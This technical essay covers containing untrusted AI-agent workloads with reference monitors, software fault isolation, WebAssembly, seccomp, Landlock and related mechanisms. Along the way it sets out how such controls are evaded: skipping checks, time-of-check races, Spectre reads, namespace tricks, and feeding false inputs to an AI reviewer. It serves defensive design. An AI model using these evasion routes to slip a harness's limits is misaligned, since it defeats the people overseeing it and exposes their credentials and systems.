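These stopping points rest on assumptions. Anderson assumes that the hardware works, that locks protect the building, and that the system identifies its users correctly. Anderson also warns of "trap doors", hidden entrances that a programmer might plant in the operating system or introduce through a compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions. The panel therefore wanted people with security clearances to write the security code in a secure environment. The operator is a safe stopping point only if the workload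 cannot impersonate the operator or show the operator false information. A trusted path is meant to prevent both.

With an outside boundary, people don't have to trust the workload, which is large and may change with every package the agent installs. They still have to trust the components that enforce the boundary, but these are a fixed set that can be examined in advance. The smaller this set is, the more assurance the examination gives.

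Keeping it small has proved difficult. Anderson's panel hoped the software part, which it called the security kernel, would be a small fraction of an operating system. Twelve years later Rushby complained that security kernels tended to be large, complex and unstructured. He proposed dividing the work. A bottom layer would only keep programs apart and control the channels between them. Above it, each shared resource, such as a file store or a telephone line, would have its own checker, so that reviewers could examine one job at a time. Researchers have since formally proved a small kernel correct.

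The worry about endless guards is better founded when the guard is another AI model. Li and colleagues studied a Codex CLI feature in which a reviewing model approves or rejects the agent's actions. The reviewer reads tool output and the agent's own justification, and its verdict goes into a file that the agent can write. They did not try to trick the reviewer, and it blocked the action in every test where its reply was missing or malformed. But a third model that read the same text would be open to the same false inputs, so adding more reviewers of this kind never produces a component that the workload cannot influence.

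### Necessary but not sufficient

The conclusion is only that a control beyond the workload's reach is necessary to contain a workload that does not cooperate. The workload may still do harm with such a control in place.

Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, claims that the reference monitor's properties are both necessary and sufficient for the secure enforcement of access controls. This claim is narrower than it sounds, because Irvine stresses that the concept applies to any policy, appropriate or not. If the developer's rules mistakenly allow the agent to read the credentials folder, a perfect monitor will allow it too.

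Irvine also recalls a 1997 debate at a leading security conference about whether the concept still suited modern systems. The concept's defenders won by a large margin, which shows what specialists believed at the time but doesn't settle the question.

Loscocco and colleagues limit their own proposal in the same way. An electronic shop may need a digital signature on every transaction, and they think an application can handle this better than the operating system can, as long as the operating system protects the application. Li and colleagues likewise consider moving a check outside the model "necessary but not sufficient", because the check must also cover every path.

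### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. The class includes reference monitors, firewalls and most protection in operating systems and hardware. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done in a different run, so there are some policies it cannot enforce, however well it is built. Letting the monitor return an error instead of halting the program does not enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

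Write *p*(*r*) for the statement that a run *r* is acceptable. Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

- **The policy judges each run separately.** A program complies if *p*(*r*) is true for every run *r* that it can produce.
- **A violation is permanent.** If *p*(*r*) is false for a finite run *r*, it is also false for every longer run that begins with *r*.
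- **A violation shows up after finitely many steps.** If *p*(*r*) is false for an endless run *r*, it is already false for some finite opening part of *r*.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties. Informally, they say that some bad thing never happens.

A monitor needs only two states to enforce the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state where it permits everything. The first file read moves it to the second state, where it halts the program at any attempt to send. Once the program has sent a forbidden message, nothing it does later can make the run acceptable, so all three conditions hold.

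A monitor cannot exactly enforce the rule that no information may flow from a secret file to the outside. Whether a message reveals the secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor sees only one run. In Rushby's example, a guard lets a clerk with a Secret clearance fetch folders from a filing clerk in the Unclassified vault. On six trips, the clerk takes the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders. These numbers spell ENIGMA when read as positions in the alphabet, so the filing clerk has learned a secret word even though the guard was right to approve every trip.

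Promises about the future fail for another reason. Suppose a seller must eventually provide a service after receiving payment. However long the customer has waited, the seller could still deliver, so a violation never becomes certain. Halting the seller would only guarantee that the customer gets nothing.

Even a safety property may be unenforceable if the monitor cannot stop the bad event. For example, Schneider's monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing even if the monitor halts the program. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

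In practice, designers replace a policy that a monitor cannot enforce with a stricter one that it can. The developer wants to keep the access keys on the laptop, which is a rule about information flow. Rule R2 instead forbids reading the credentials folder at all. This serves the developer's aim if the folder holds the only copy of the keys, but it also blocks programs that would have used a key properly. A rule that permitted no runs would prevent all leaks, but no program could do any useful work.

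Schneider's analysis also depends on two assumptions that resemble Anderson's requirements. The program must not be able to write to the monitor's memory, and the monitor must receive a correct and complete account of the program's steps. The second is hard to satisfy. To enforce the ban on sending after reading, someone has to identify every way the program could send anything, and Schneider warns that some of those ways may lie deep inside the system.

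## Enforcement inside the same process

A system can enforce checks inside the workload's own process if it inspects or rewrites code before running it and refuses whatever does not pass. If the workload can contain any instruction, those checks are only advisory. Library wrappers, for example, are easy to undo or avoid.

### Keeping every store in its region

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) developed this idea for programs that load other people's add-ons. The POSTGRES database, for example, let users define their own data types, such as polygons, and ran the code for them inside the database's process. A bug in that code could corrupt the database. Each add-on could have run in its own process, but a call between processes often took 100 to 1,000 times as long as an ordinary function call, and some database queries made more than 100,000 such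 calls.

Software fault isolation keeps the add-on in the same process but assigns it two regions of memory, one for its code and one for its data. The add-on may write only to the data region and jump only to instructions in the code region. Many of these writes and jumps have a fixed target address, which a tool can check in advance. For those that compute their target while the program runs, a modified compiler inserts two extra instructions that force the address into the right region.

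Suppose the add-on's data region runs from 0x10000000 to 0x1FFFFFFF. These are hexadecimal numbers of eight digits, so the region consists of every address whose first digit is 1. Now the add-on tries to store a value at 0x2ABC1234:

1. The first inserted instruction clears the leading digit, which turns 0x2ABC1234 into 0x0ABC1234.
2. The second sets the leading digit to the region's prefix, which gives 0x1ABC1234.
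3. The store writes to 0x1ABC1234.

An address that was already in the region comes out unchanged, so a correct program behaves as before. A faulty or hostile program damages only its own data. The inserted code does not detect or report the bad address. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that checks whether the address is in the region and stops the program if it isn't. This helps with debugging but takes four instructions.

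### What the verifier has to guarantee

The two inserted instructions would not contain the add-on if it could jump past them, and a jump with a computed target can land on any instruction in the code region, including the store itself. The solution is to reserve a few of the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the values it is working on. Every computed store takes its address from a reserved register, and only the inserted code may change that register. If the add-on jumps straight to the store, the register still holds the address left by the last check, so the add-on can write only inside the region it is allowed to write to.

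The add-on must also be unable to change its checked code. If its code region covers the addresses that begin with 2, the store to 0x2ABC1234 was aimed at the add-on's own instructions and could have erased a check. Masking sends the store to the data region instead. The add-on also can't run instructions that it writes as data, because its jumps can't leave the code region.

A third route goes through the kernel, which gives all the code in a process the same rights. An add-on that made its own system calls could close or delete files that the rest of the application needs. Wahbe and colleagues therefore replace each system call in the add-on with a request to trusted code elsewhere in the process, which decides whether the call is safe. The add-on can leave its region only through entries in a table that it cannot modify.

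A verifier checks the finished code when the application loads it. It finds each place where the code changes a reserved register and confirms that the register holds a valid address before anything can use it. If it cannot confirm this, it rejects the code. The compiler that inserted the checks can therefore be buggy or even hostile without weakening the protection. The protection still depends on the verifier, the code that handles the add-on's requests, and the hardware working correctly.

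By the three tests for an advisory control, software fault isolation is an enforced control inside a single process. The add-on cannot change the check or gain by skipping it. It also cannot misdescribe the address, because the check works on the same register that the store uses.

It also added little overhead. Confining stores and jumps slowed a set of test programs by an average of 4.3% on two types of workstation. In four POSTGRES queries that used polygon code, the slowdown was between 1.7% and 5.7%, while Wahbe and colleagues estimated 19% to 39% for separate processes. With only stores and jumps confined, however, an add-on could still read everything in the application's memory. When the compiler inserted checks on reads too, the average slowdown rose to about 22% on one type of workstation and 18% on the other.

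McCamant and Morrisett point out in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the original method worked only on processors with simple, regular instructions. On the x86 chips in most PCs, instructions vary in length, and a jump into the middle of one can make the processor read the remaining bytes as a different instruction that no verifier examined. McCamant and Morrisett's version pads the code into blocks of equal size and lets computed jumps land only at the start of a block.

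### Checks for other rules

Rewriting can also enforce rules unrelated to memory regions. An inlined reference monitor is a set of checks that a tool inserts into a program wherever the program does something the policy covers. For example, to enforce Schneider's rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file, the tool adds a variable that starts at 0, code that sets it to 1 at every file read, and a test before every send that halts the program if the variable is 1.

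That variable is the monitor's only record of the run, so the program must not be able to write to it. The program also must not be able to jump past the tests. Software fault isolation can guarantee both. An inlined monitor can also check events that never reach the kernel, such as a call from one function to another inside the program. But Schneider's warning about hidden ways to send still applies, because the tool can only insert tests where it recognizes a send.

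### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable code format that runs in web browsers alongside JavaScript and, increasingly, on servers. Developers usually write in another language, such as C or Rust, and compile to it. MIT CSAIL's 2026 lecture notes, *Software fault isolation*, describe it as a modern form of the same technique. The difference is that much of the protection comes from the format, which has no instruction that could express certain violations.

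A WebAssembly program, called a module, uses memory arranged as an array numbered from zero. An address is only a position in that array, so the module cannot refer to memory elsewhere in the process. If a position is past the end of the array, the program stops. WebAssembly's *Security* page describes similar limits on jumps. A module can call only functions declared when it loads, which it identifies by number. Branches must stay within the current function. The record of where each function returns is kept outside the array, where the module cannot overwrite it, and the compiled code cannot change while it runs.

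A module with only these abilities could calculate but could not open a file. The host, meaning the program that loads the module, provides everything else. Wasmtime is a widely used program for running WebAssembly outside browsers. Its *Security* page explains that a module has no raw access to system calls and can use only the functions that the host has explicitly linked to it. For files, Wasmtime follows a standard that limits a module to the files and directories the host has given it.

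In the developer's example, the setup script could be a WebAssembly module. The host would give it write access to the project folder (R1), no access to the credentials folder (R2) and one function that downloads from the package registry (R3). The module would have no function for requesting the credentials folder, so nothing would need to check for such requests. This resembles Rushby's corridors, which lead each clerk only to the permitted vaults.

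The arrangement is only as strict as the functions the host supplies. If one of them runs any shell command it is given, the command starts an ordinary process under the developer's account, outside WebAssembly's limits. The isolation also depends on the compiler that turns WebAssembly into processor instructions. Wasmtime guards against one possible compiler error, which treats a large memory offset as negative, by leaving two gigabytes of unusable addresses in front of each module's memory. The MIT notes cover two research systems that reduce this dependence on the compiler. One has a formal proof of its isolation, and the other translates modules into Rust so Rust's compiler enforces the limits.

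WebAssembly does much less to protect a module from its own bugs. A bug can overwrite neighboring data within the module's own array, and an attacker may be able to make the module call the wrong function among those it declares. This matters little for containment, because the host should already assume that the module will misuse any access it has.

### Java's Security Manager

Java's first release included an in-process control called the Security Manager, which Java's maintainers have now withdrawn. It was built for applets, small programs that a browser downloaded and ran inside a web page. The checks were in Java's standard library. When a program tried to open a file, for example, the library method first called the Security Manager to check whether the program had permission. An applet could not simply overwrite these checks, because Java, like WebAssembly, does not let ordinary code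 write to arbitrary memory.

That was manageable when the library had eight packages. But the library grew quickly, and every new method that touched a file, a network connection or another protected resource needed its own check. By the time *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) proposed disabling the Security Manager, more than 1,000 methods had to check for permission, and over 1,200 others had to assert the library's own, stronger permission. Even a program that asked for the local time could need such an assertion, because Java looks up time zones in an internal file that the program might not be allowed to read.

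OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal that deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17, gives several reasons why developers avoided it:

- **Permissions were hard to write.** A developer who wanted only to limit which folder a program could read still had to list every other permission the program needed. There was no way to allow everything except reading files.
- **Permissions spread.** The Security Manager checked all the code that had led up to an action. If a library needed a permission, the application calling it often needed the same one, even if it had no use for it.
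- **The checks were slow**, so Java left them off by default for programs started from the command line.

Mullan and Buckley add that most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager granted all permissions to their code, which defeated its purpose. Applets had disappeared, and most current threats to Java programs come from malicious data, which the Security Manager did little to protect against. By OpenJDK's count, the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness.

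Java 24 exits with an error if a program is started with the Security Manager enabled. The maintainers expected to delete more than 50,000 lines of code, including tests, some of which checked that old sandbox escapes no longer worked. They advise developers to confine Java programs as they would any others, with containers, hypervisors or operating-system features.

These reasons mostly concern the effort the checks required and how little they were used. They show how hard complete mediation becomes when checks are scattered through a large, growing library, but not that a check in the same process must fail. A Java program started with the whole library available, so every dangerous method needed its own call to the access check. A WebAssembly module can call only the outside functions its host provides, so a function that the host's developers overlook stays unavailable.

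Java's maintainers still suggest that developers rewrite code as it loads if they want to stop an add-on from shutting down the whole program. Mullan and Buckley include an example, but they offer it as a way to intercept calls, not as a defense against hostile code. Inserting a check is easier than guaranteeing that it will run, which requires a verifier or something equivalent.

### The Node.js vm module

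Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its `vm` module runs code in a separate "context" with its own global variables, which is easy to mistake for a sandbox. The documentation, *VM (executing JavaScript)*, warns that the module "is not a security mechanism" and that nobody should use it to run untrusted code. Older versions used the word "sandbox" but explained that it meant only a separate context and implied no security guarantees.

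Giving code a new set of global variables changes which names it starts with. This helps keep two scripts from accidentally overwriting each other's variables, but it does not limit what the code can reach. The module does not guarantee, as a WebAssembly host does, that the code is confined to what its caller supplied.

Node.js has since added a permission model that lets an operator start a program with, for example, no network access or access to only one folder. Node.js' *Permissions* page, in the documentation for version 26, calls this a "seat belt" for trusted code and says that malicious code can bypass it. The file restrictions apply to Node's main file module, and the page does not guarantee that they apply to other modules, such as the one for databases. Under its security policy, Node trusts any code it is asked to run, so it leaves the containment of hostile code to the operating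 system.

A seat belt of this kind is a sensible advisory control that can stop a well-meant script from deleting the wrong folder. Relying on it to contain the setup script would be a mistake that the documentation warns against.

### Speculative execution and secrets in shared memory

In 2018, a class of processor weaknesses called Spectre led many specialists to stop believing that a well-designed language could keep one piece of code from reading another's secrets in the same process.

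Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next. Suppose a program checks that a position lies within an array before reading it. If the array's length is slow to arrive from memory, the processor may predict that the check will pass and do the read early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, and the program never receives the value. But the discarded work can affect which data is in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and later instructions run slightly faster when their data is there. Code that can measure these timing differences may be able to work out the value it was not allowed to read.

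The program still performs the check, but the processor has run ahead of it. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) found that on most processors of the time, code that obeyed every rule of its language could use the effects of this to read all the memory in its process. They worked at Google on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and built working demonstrations in JavaScript, WebAssembly and C++.

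These weaknesses let code read other memory in the same process but not change it. The processor discards stores made on a wrong guess, so software fault isolation still confines stores to their region. But if the process holds an access key, code that reads the key can use it to make changes elsewhere.

Mcilroy and colleagues tried to fix the problem in software. They first made the processor wait at every branch, which made a standard JavaScript test run 2.8 times slower. A faster method, similar to the masking in software fault isolation, set out-of-bounds array indexes to zero using arithmetic, which does not depend on branch prediction. The slowdown was about 10%, or 19% for a broader version that also protected other kinds of checks. Neither method gave complete protection. In one form of the weakness, the processor predicts that an earlier store does not affect a later read, so it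 briefly uses an out-of-date value. They found no practical way to prevent this in software.

Making clocks less precise didn't solve the problem either, because a program can repeat and amplify a tiny timing difference until even a coarse clock can measure it. The repairs were also fragile. An engineer once improved a later stage of V8's compiler and unintentionally removed protections that an earlier stage had inserted.

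Chrome shipped some of these measures, then changed its main defense to site isolation, which puts code from different websites in different processes. Each site's process then doesn't contain the data that its code must not read. This defense still depends on the processor to keep processes separate. One related weakness let a process read the kernel's memory on some chips, and another could be exploited across processes that shared a processor core until Intel changed how its chips behaved. Hardware makers can fix such faults at the boundary between processes, but two scripts in the same process had no such boundary between them.

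### Sharing a process in 2026

Some services still put code from different customers in one process because it is much cheaper. Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' JavaScript on Cloudflare's servers, can run code from tens of thousands of customers in a single process. Cloudflare uses V8 to keep the customers apart and has added several other protections.

*Safe in the sandbox* (Corry and Gupta, September 2025) describes two of them. The first is V8's sandbox, which is similar to address masking. Inside the memory that holds a script's objects, V8 replaces full addresses with 32-bit distances from a fixed starting point. A 32-bit number cannot exceed about 4.3 billion, so even if an attacker corrupts one, it still points within the same four gigabytes.

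The second uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels areas of memory and lets the running code use only areas with certain labels. Cloudflare had about 12 labels to distribute among far more scripts. If labels were assigned at random, a stray access to another script's memory would hit a mismatched label and fail about 11 times in 12. For errors that start inside V8's sandbox, Cloudflare improved on this by giving different labels to sandboxes within reach of each other.

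Corry and Gupta mention that an attacker who could run arbitrary processor instructions could switch the keys off, since changing them does not require kernel mode. The hardware check therefore restricts a script only as long as V8 prevents the script from running an instruction that changes the keys. Ordinary compiled code, which nobody has verified, could remove the restriction from itself.

These measures reduce the risk from Spectre but don't eliminate it. *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (Schwarzl and Pedersen, August 2026) reports that researchers read a test secret belonging to another script in the same process. The attack worked because the design wrongly assumed that monitoring would identify a suspicious script in time to isolate it. Cloudflare has since blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone had used it, but Schwarzl and Pedersen say that neither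 the V8 sandbox nor the memory keys fully prevent such attacks. Cloudflare still moves suspicious scripts into separate processes. According to its *Security model* page, it does the same for scripts that a developer is inspecting with a debugger, because that part of V8 has received less security testing.

Wasmtime protects some kinds of jumps and table lookups against Spectre, and its documentation describes other Spectre defenses as ongoing research. An operator who only needs to stop a module from changing things outside its sandbox can reasonably rely on WebAssembly. If the same process holds secrets that the module must not learn, running the module in a separate process is much safer.

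### The power to write and the power to skip

As a rule of thumb, a control inside an ordinary program's process is therefore only advisory, but this does not hold for all programs. Whether a control can be enforced depends on whether the workload can write to it, skip it or give it false information. Putting the control in a separate process removes much of that ability. Verification does too, by admitting only code that lacks the instructions needed to interfere with the control. Protecting secrets also requires preventing the workload from reading them indirectly, and process boundaries have proved more dependable for this.

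By the same principle, whether a check in an AI agent's harness is effective depends on how the agent can run code. If the agent can run code only as WebAssembly modules, and the harness supplies a few narrow functions, the harness can enforce R1 and R3 from within its own process, but it should keep the credentials for R2 out of that process. If the agent has a shell, verifying every program it might start is rarely practical, so the check has to be somewhere those programs' system calls must pass through.

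## Enforcement by the operating system kernel

A shell command can start any program, but that program can open files and network connections only through the kernel. Linux lets an ordinary process set restrictions on itself. The kernel enforces them on that process and on everything it starts later, and the process cannot remove them.

A program can set restrictions on itself that untrusted code cannot later remove, as long as it sets them before that code runs. When a harness starts a shell, it first creates a child process that is still running the harness's own code. The child gives the kernel its restrictions and only then calls execve to become the shell. By the time any untrusted code runs, the rules are in the kernel's memory, where user-mode code cannot write, and no system call removes them.

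### Seccomp

Seccomp is the Linux feature for refusing system calls. In its strict mode, a process can only read and write files it has already opened, exit, and return from handling a signal (an interruption sent by the kernel or another process). That is enough for code that only calculates, but a compiler would not work because it could not open its source files.

Filter mode lets a developer choose which calls to permit. Kerrisk (2023), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, calls a filter a "declaration that we don't trust subsequently executed code". The filter is a short program in a restricted language, and the kernel itself runs it:

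1. The child process builds a filter that permits the calls an ordinary build needs and refuses the rest, such as those for debugging other processes.
2. It passes the filter to the kernel, which checks that the filter is valid and copies it into kernel memory.
3. The child calls execve and becomes the shell. The filter stays in force, and every process the shell starts inherits it.
4. Whenever one of these processes makes a system call, the kernel runs the filter before doing any of the work. The filter receives the call's number, the calling convention, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six argument values.
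5. The filter returns a verdict. Depending on the verdict, the kernel carries out the call, returns an error, kills the process, or passes the request to another process to handle.

A process may install more filters if the existing filter permits it. The kernel runs all of them at every call and applies the strictest result, so adding a filter that allows everything has no effect. According to a comment in the Linux kernel's source code, a filter should never change once the kernel has attached it to a process.

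A workload therefore cannot alter its filter, and it cannot skip the filter because the kernel runs it on every system call. The main exceptions are requests that never become system calls. For example, the kernel may share the current time through memory that every process can read, so a filter cannot reliably stop a program from reading the clock.

Another part of the workload can't falsify a system call's arguments while the filter runs, because they come from processor registers that the kernel saves when the call begins. But a filter can still misinterpret them. On x86-64 chips, some system calls have more than one number, and the kernel ignores part of certain values that the filter receives in full. A filter that lists forbidden calls may miss one that arrives in an unexpected form, and it will also miss dangerous calls that later kernels add. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* therefore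 strongly recommends listing the permitted calls instead.

Seccomp's larger limitation is that its filters cannot read file names. When a program opens a file, the register holds only the address of the file's name in the program's memory, and a filter cannot follow addresses. It can forbid opening files altogether but cannot distinguish a project file from an access key. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* page, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build sandboxes. Its main use is to reduce the kernel code that a workload can reach.

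### The no_new_privs flag

On Linux, a process can sometimes gain authority by starting a program. For example, `sudo` has its setuid bit set, so it runs as root no matter who starts it. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* page describes a general way to prevent this, available since Linux 3.5. Once a process sets the `no_new_privs` flag, `execve`, the system call that runs a new program, no longer gives it any rights it did not already have. The Linux man-pages' *PR SET NO NEW PRIVS* (2026) page confirms that a process cannot clear the flag, that its children inherit it, and that it stays set after `execve`.

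An unprivileged process must set this flag before installing a seccomp filter, because an attacker could otherwise use a filter to keep a program running as root. Some programs start as root and make a system call to give up that authority before doing something risky. The attacker's filter could block the call and report success, so the program would continue as root while behaving as if it had ordinary rights. With the flag set, the program never receives root's authority.

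The flag also helps with containment on its own. An agent whose account can use `sudo` without a password can normally become root at any time. If the harness sets `no_new_privs` first, `sudo` still starts but does not gain root privileges. The flag does not remove privileges from a process that is already root, or stop a workload from asking a running privileged service to act on its behalf.

### Landlock

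A check can tell one file from another only after the kernel has worked out which file the program means. Linux has places throughout its code where security modules can run such checks. One of these modules, Landlock, has been part of Linux since version 5.13 and lets any process restrict itself without help from an administrator.

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains how a process restricts itself. The process first lists the kinds of action it will give up, such as reading files, writing files and connecting to other machines, and then adds exceptions. To add an exception for files, it opens a folder and passes it to the kernel with the rights it will keep there and in everything below. Finally, it sets no_new_privs and makes a system call that puts the rules into force.

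After that, the process and its future children can add restrictions but never remove any. Each set of rules forms a layer, and there can be up to 16. The kernel allows an action only if every layer and the ordinary permission checks permit it, so Landlock can't give a process any access it lacked before.

Landlock also blocks some indirect routes to a forbidden file. A workload cannot move a file from a read-only folder into a writable one to edit it, because the kernel refuses any move that would give the workload more rights over the file. Nor can the workload use debugging calls to take over an unrestricted process. The developer can also stop it from sending signals to processes outside the sandbox or connecting to them through local sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. Without the socket restriction, an outside program might read a forbidden file and pass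 the contents to the workload.

The rules have gaps. Files already open when the restriction began are not covered, so a harness should close the developer's credentials file before it starts the shell. Landlock also cannot yet restrict some actions on files, including changes to permissions and ownership. A workload that may write only in the project folder could therefore still change the permissions on the developer's other files, even though it could not open them for writing.

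Network rules cover TCP and, in newer versions, UDP, the two main protocols programs use to exchange data over the internet. The rules specify port numbers, which identify a service on a machine, but not the machine itself. Encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443, so a rule that lets a workload reach a package registry on that port also lets it reach nearly every other website.

Landlock has gained features over the years, so a program may run on a kernel that lacks some of them. Salaün recommends applying whatever restrictions the kernel supports, and the sample code prints a message and continues if Landlock is missing. This is sensible for a program such as a document viewer that uses Landlock to limit the damage from its own bugs, since partial protection is better than none and users still want to read their documents. A harness that relies on Landlock to contain a hostile workload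 should refuse to start instead.

### Namespaces, SELinux and Seatbelt

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a system resource. Processes in their own mount namespace see only the folders mounted there, and those in their own network namespace have only the connections set up for them, which may be none. Containers use namespaces, as does bubblewrap, a small Linux sandboxing tool. If the credentials folder is missing from the workload's mount namespace, the workload has no path to it, so no rule is needed to block access.

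Salaün cautions that Linux namespaces were not designed for access control, and that their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted processes manipulate them. On a standard kernel, an ordinary process can create a user namespace and gain all of root's powers inside it. Those powers apply only to the namespace's resources, but using them runs kernel code that ordinary processes can't normally reach. The no_new_privs flag does not prevent this, but the newest version of Landlock can, by limiting which namespaces a process may create and which of root's powers it may use.

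SELinux provides mandatory access control, in which only an administrator can set the rules. Loscocco and Smalley called for this kind of control in 1998 and went on to build it. SELinux attaches labels to processes and files, and a policy lists what a process with one label may do to a file with another. The kernel checks this policy as well as the ordinary permissions, even for processes running as root.

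With SELinux, an administrator could give the agent and its child processes one label and the credentials folder another, then leave out any rule that lets the first access the second. Someone has to write that policy, though, because Linux distributions that include SELinux mostly use it to confine system services and place few extra limits on a logged-in user's programs. Enabling SELinux on a laptop therefore does not by itself stop an agent from reading the developer's keys.

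Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, applies a profile to a process and its children. The profile lists permitted and forbidden operations, and the kernel enforces it. Seatbelt checks a file's real location after following any links. A rule for the temporary folder `/tmp` must therefore name `/private/tmp`, the folder it links to, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code.

### Three rules in the kernel's terms

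Of the developer's three rules, R1, to write only in the project folder, fits these mechanisms best. Landlock can grant write access to that folder alone, and bubblewrap can make everything else read-only. But the kernel has no information about what a written file is for. If the setup script plants a harmful command in the project's test suite, the kernel will allow the write. The command will then run outside the sandbox the next time the developer runs the tests by hand.

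Landlock can't directly express R2, which forbids reading the credentials folder, because R2 is an exception to a broad permission. If one Landlock rule grants read access to the whole home folder, no other rule in the same layer can take back part of it. The harness has to grant access to the other folders one by one and leave out the credentials folder. Bubblewrap can instead cover the credentials folder with an empty one, and a Seatbelt profile can deny access to it by name.

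All of these methods protect a location, so if the developer pasted an access key into a settings file inside the project, the workload may read it there. Many tools also keep keys in environment variables, which are values that each process normally passes to the programs it starts. A process can read its own variables without a system call, so the harness has to remove the keys before it starts the shell.

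R3, to contact only one package registry, is the hardest to enforce. Seccomp cannot inspect a connection's destination, because the program passes it as a pointer, which seccomp cannot follow. Landlock can check the port but not the machine. A network namespace with no outside connection blocks the registry along with everything else. Sandboxes often use such a namespace and add a single connection to a proxy that checks destinations. The kernel then ensures that the workload can reach the network only through the proxy.

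### Checking data that the workload can still change

The kernel's built-in checks are limited, so developers often want to use a supervisor, a separate process that can look up a host name or apply a complicated rule. A seccomp filter can refer a system call to the supervisor, and the kernel pauses the thread that made the call. (A thread is one of several streams of instructions that can run at once in a single process.) The supervisor can read the workload's memory to get the details of the call. It then either supplies a result or tells the kernel to continue with the call.

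This goes wrong if the supervisor tells the kernel to continue. The kernel has paused only one thread, and others may share the same memory:

1. A thread asks to open a file in the project folder. The kernel pauses the thread and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor reads the file's name, finds that the rules allow it, and tells the kernel to continue.
3. Before the kernel reads the name for itself, another thread replaces it with the path of an access key.
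4. The kernel opens the access key.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The rule was correct, and the workload could not alter the supervisor, which ran as a separate process. But the workload supplied one input for the check and a different one for the action, so the control is advisory under the third test, false inputs.

The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* page warns developers never to rely on seccomp user notification to enforce a security policy. Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added the warning after a report from Jann Horn of Google. The feature's main purpose is to extend what a workload can do, not to contain it. It lets a privileged supervisor do something that the kernel would not let the workload do alone, such as mount a disk inside a container. The supervisor can safely tell the kernel to continue with a request only if some other check would catch the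 request even after the workload had rewritten it.

The problem was already well known. In 2003 Garfinkel listed such races among the common faults of security tools that intercept system calls. In 2007 Watson showed that they defeated several published tools in practice, because those tools assumed that a program's request would not change between the check and the action.

The remedy is to copy the request, then check and act on the copy. The Linux kernel documentation advises a supervisor to read every argument into its own memory before making any decision. The race remains if the kernel then rereads the original arguments, so the supervisor also has to carry out the operation itself and give the workload the result, such as an open file.

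A supervisor that copies data from the workload's memory can still copy the wrong data. If the paused thread dies, the kernel may reuse its ID for an unrelated process, and the supervisor would then read that process's memory. A signal can also interrupt the paused call, after which the workload may use the same memory for something else. According to the Linux man-pages, the supervisor must therefore confirm after each read, before using the data, that the call is still waiting.

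Landlock avoids the race because its check runs inside the kernel. The kernel copies the file's name once, finds the file, and applies Landlock's rules to that file. The workload can't affect the check by changing the name in its own memory after the copy.

The same problem can occur on disk. A path inside the project folder may be a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another location. Anthropic notes that Claude Cowork has to follow such links before it validates a path, because a link inside an authorized folder could otherwise lead outside it. If the workload can change the link after validation, the path can still lead outside the folder. It is safer to open the file first and then check which file was opened.

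### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox for AI agents that leaves as little as possible to a supervisor. It enforces each rule at the earliest point that can decide it reliably. Landlock and seccomp enforce everything the developer can specify before the program starts, including which folders it may use. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on what the program does while running. If none of these can decide without a race, Sandlock refuses the action.

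For the developer's agent, Landlock would enforce R1 and R2. The supervisor would enforce R3, because R3 names a particular machine. Sandlock looks up the registry's network address once, at the start, and reuses it. When the workload tries to connect, the supervisor reads the destination once and compares its copy with the permitted address. It then makes the connection itself, using a duplicate of the workload's socket, so the kernel never reads the destination from the workload's memory.

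The supervisor can't start a program on the workload's behalf in the same way, because execve has to run in the process that will become the new program. If the developer wants to inspect a command's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that might share the caller's memory. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the command.

Wang and Zheng use the text of a command to recognize when a task enters a new phase, but not to contain the program, because a hostile program can rename a forbidden tool or include its own version of it. For example, an installer may need the network, while the tests that follow do not. When the test runner starts, the developer's software can use Sandlock to withdraw network access for the rest of the run.

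Sandlock's supervisor makes security decisions. The Linux manual forbids this because of the race, which Sandlock avoids by acting on a copy or freezing the other threads. The supervisor also needs protection from the workload, which runs under the same account and could ordinarily kill or debug it. Landlock's limits on signals and debugging prevent both. If the supervisor stopped for some other reason, the system calls that depend on it would fail, so the workload would lose access.

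Wang and Zheng measured the cost on one workstation with a six-core processor:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to start a trivial command | none | about 5 ms | not reported separately; total time about 44 times Sandlock's |
| Redis database, write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Median round trip for a small network message, with the supervisor checking each send | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

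The difference in database speed is within the normal variation between runs. In that test the kernel enforced fixed rules, and the supervisor did almost no work. When the supervisor handled every message, a round trip took nearly three times as long. The extra 35 microseconds would be hard to notice in a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but could matter for a program that exchanges many small messages with a local database.

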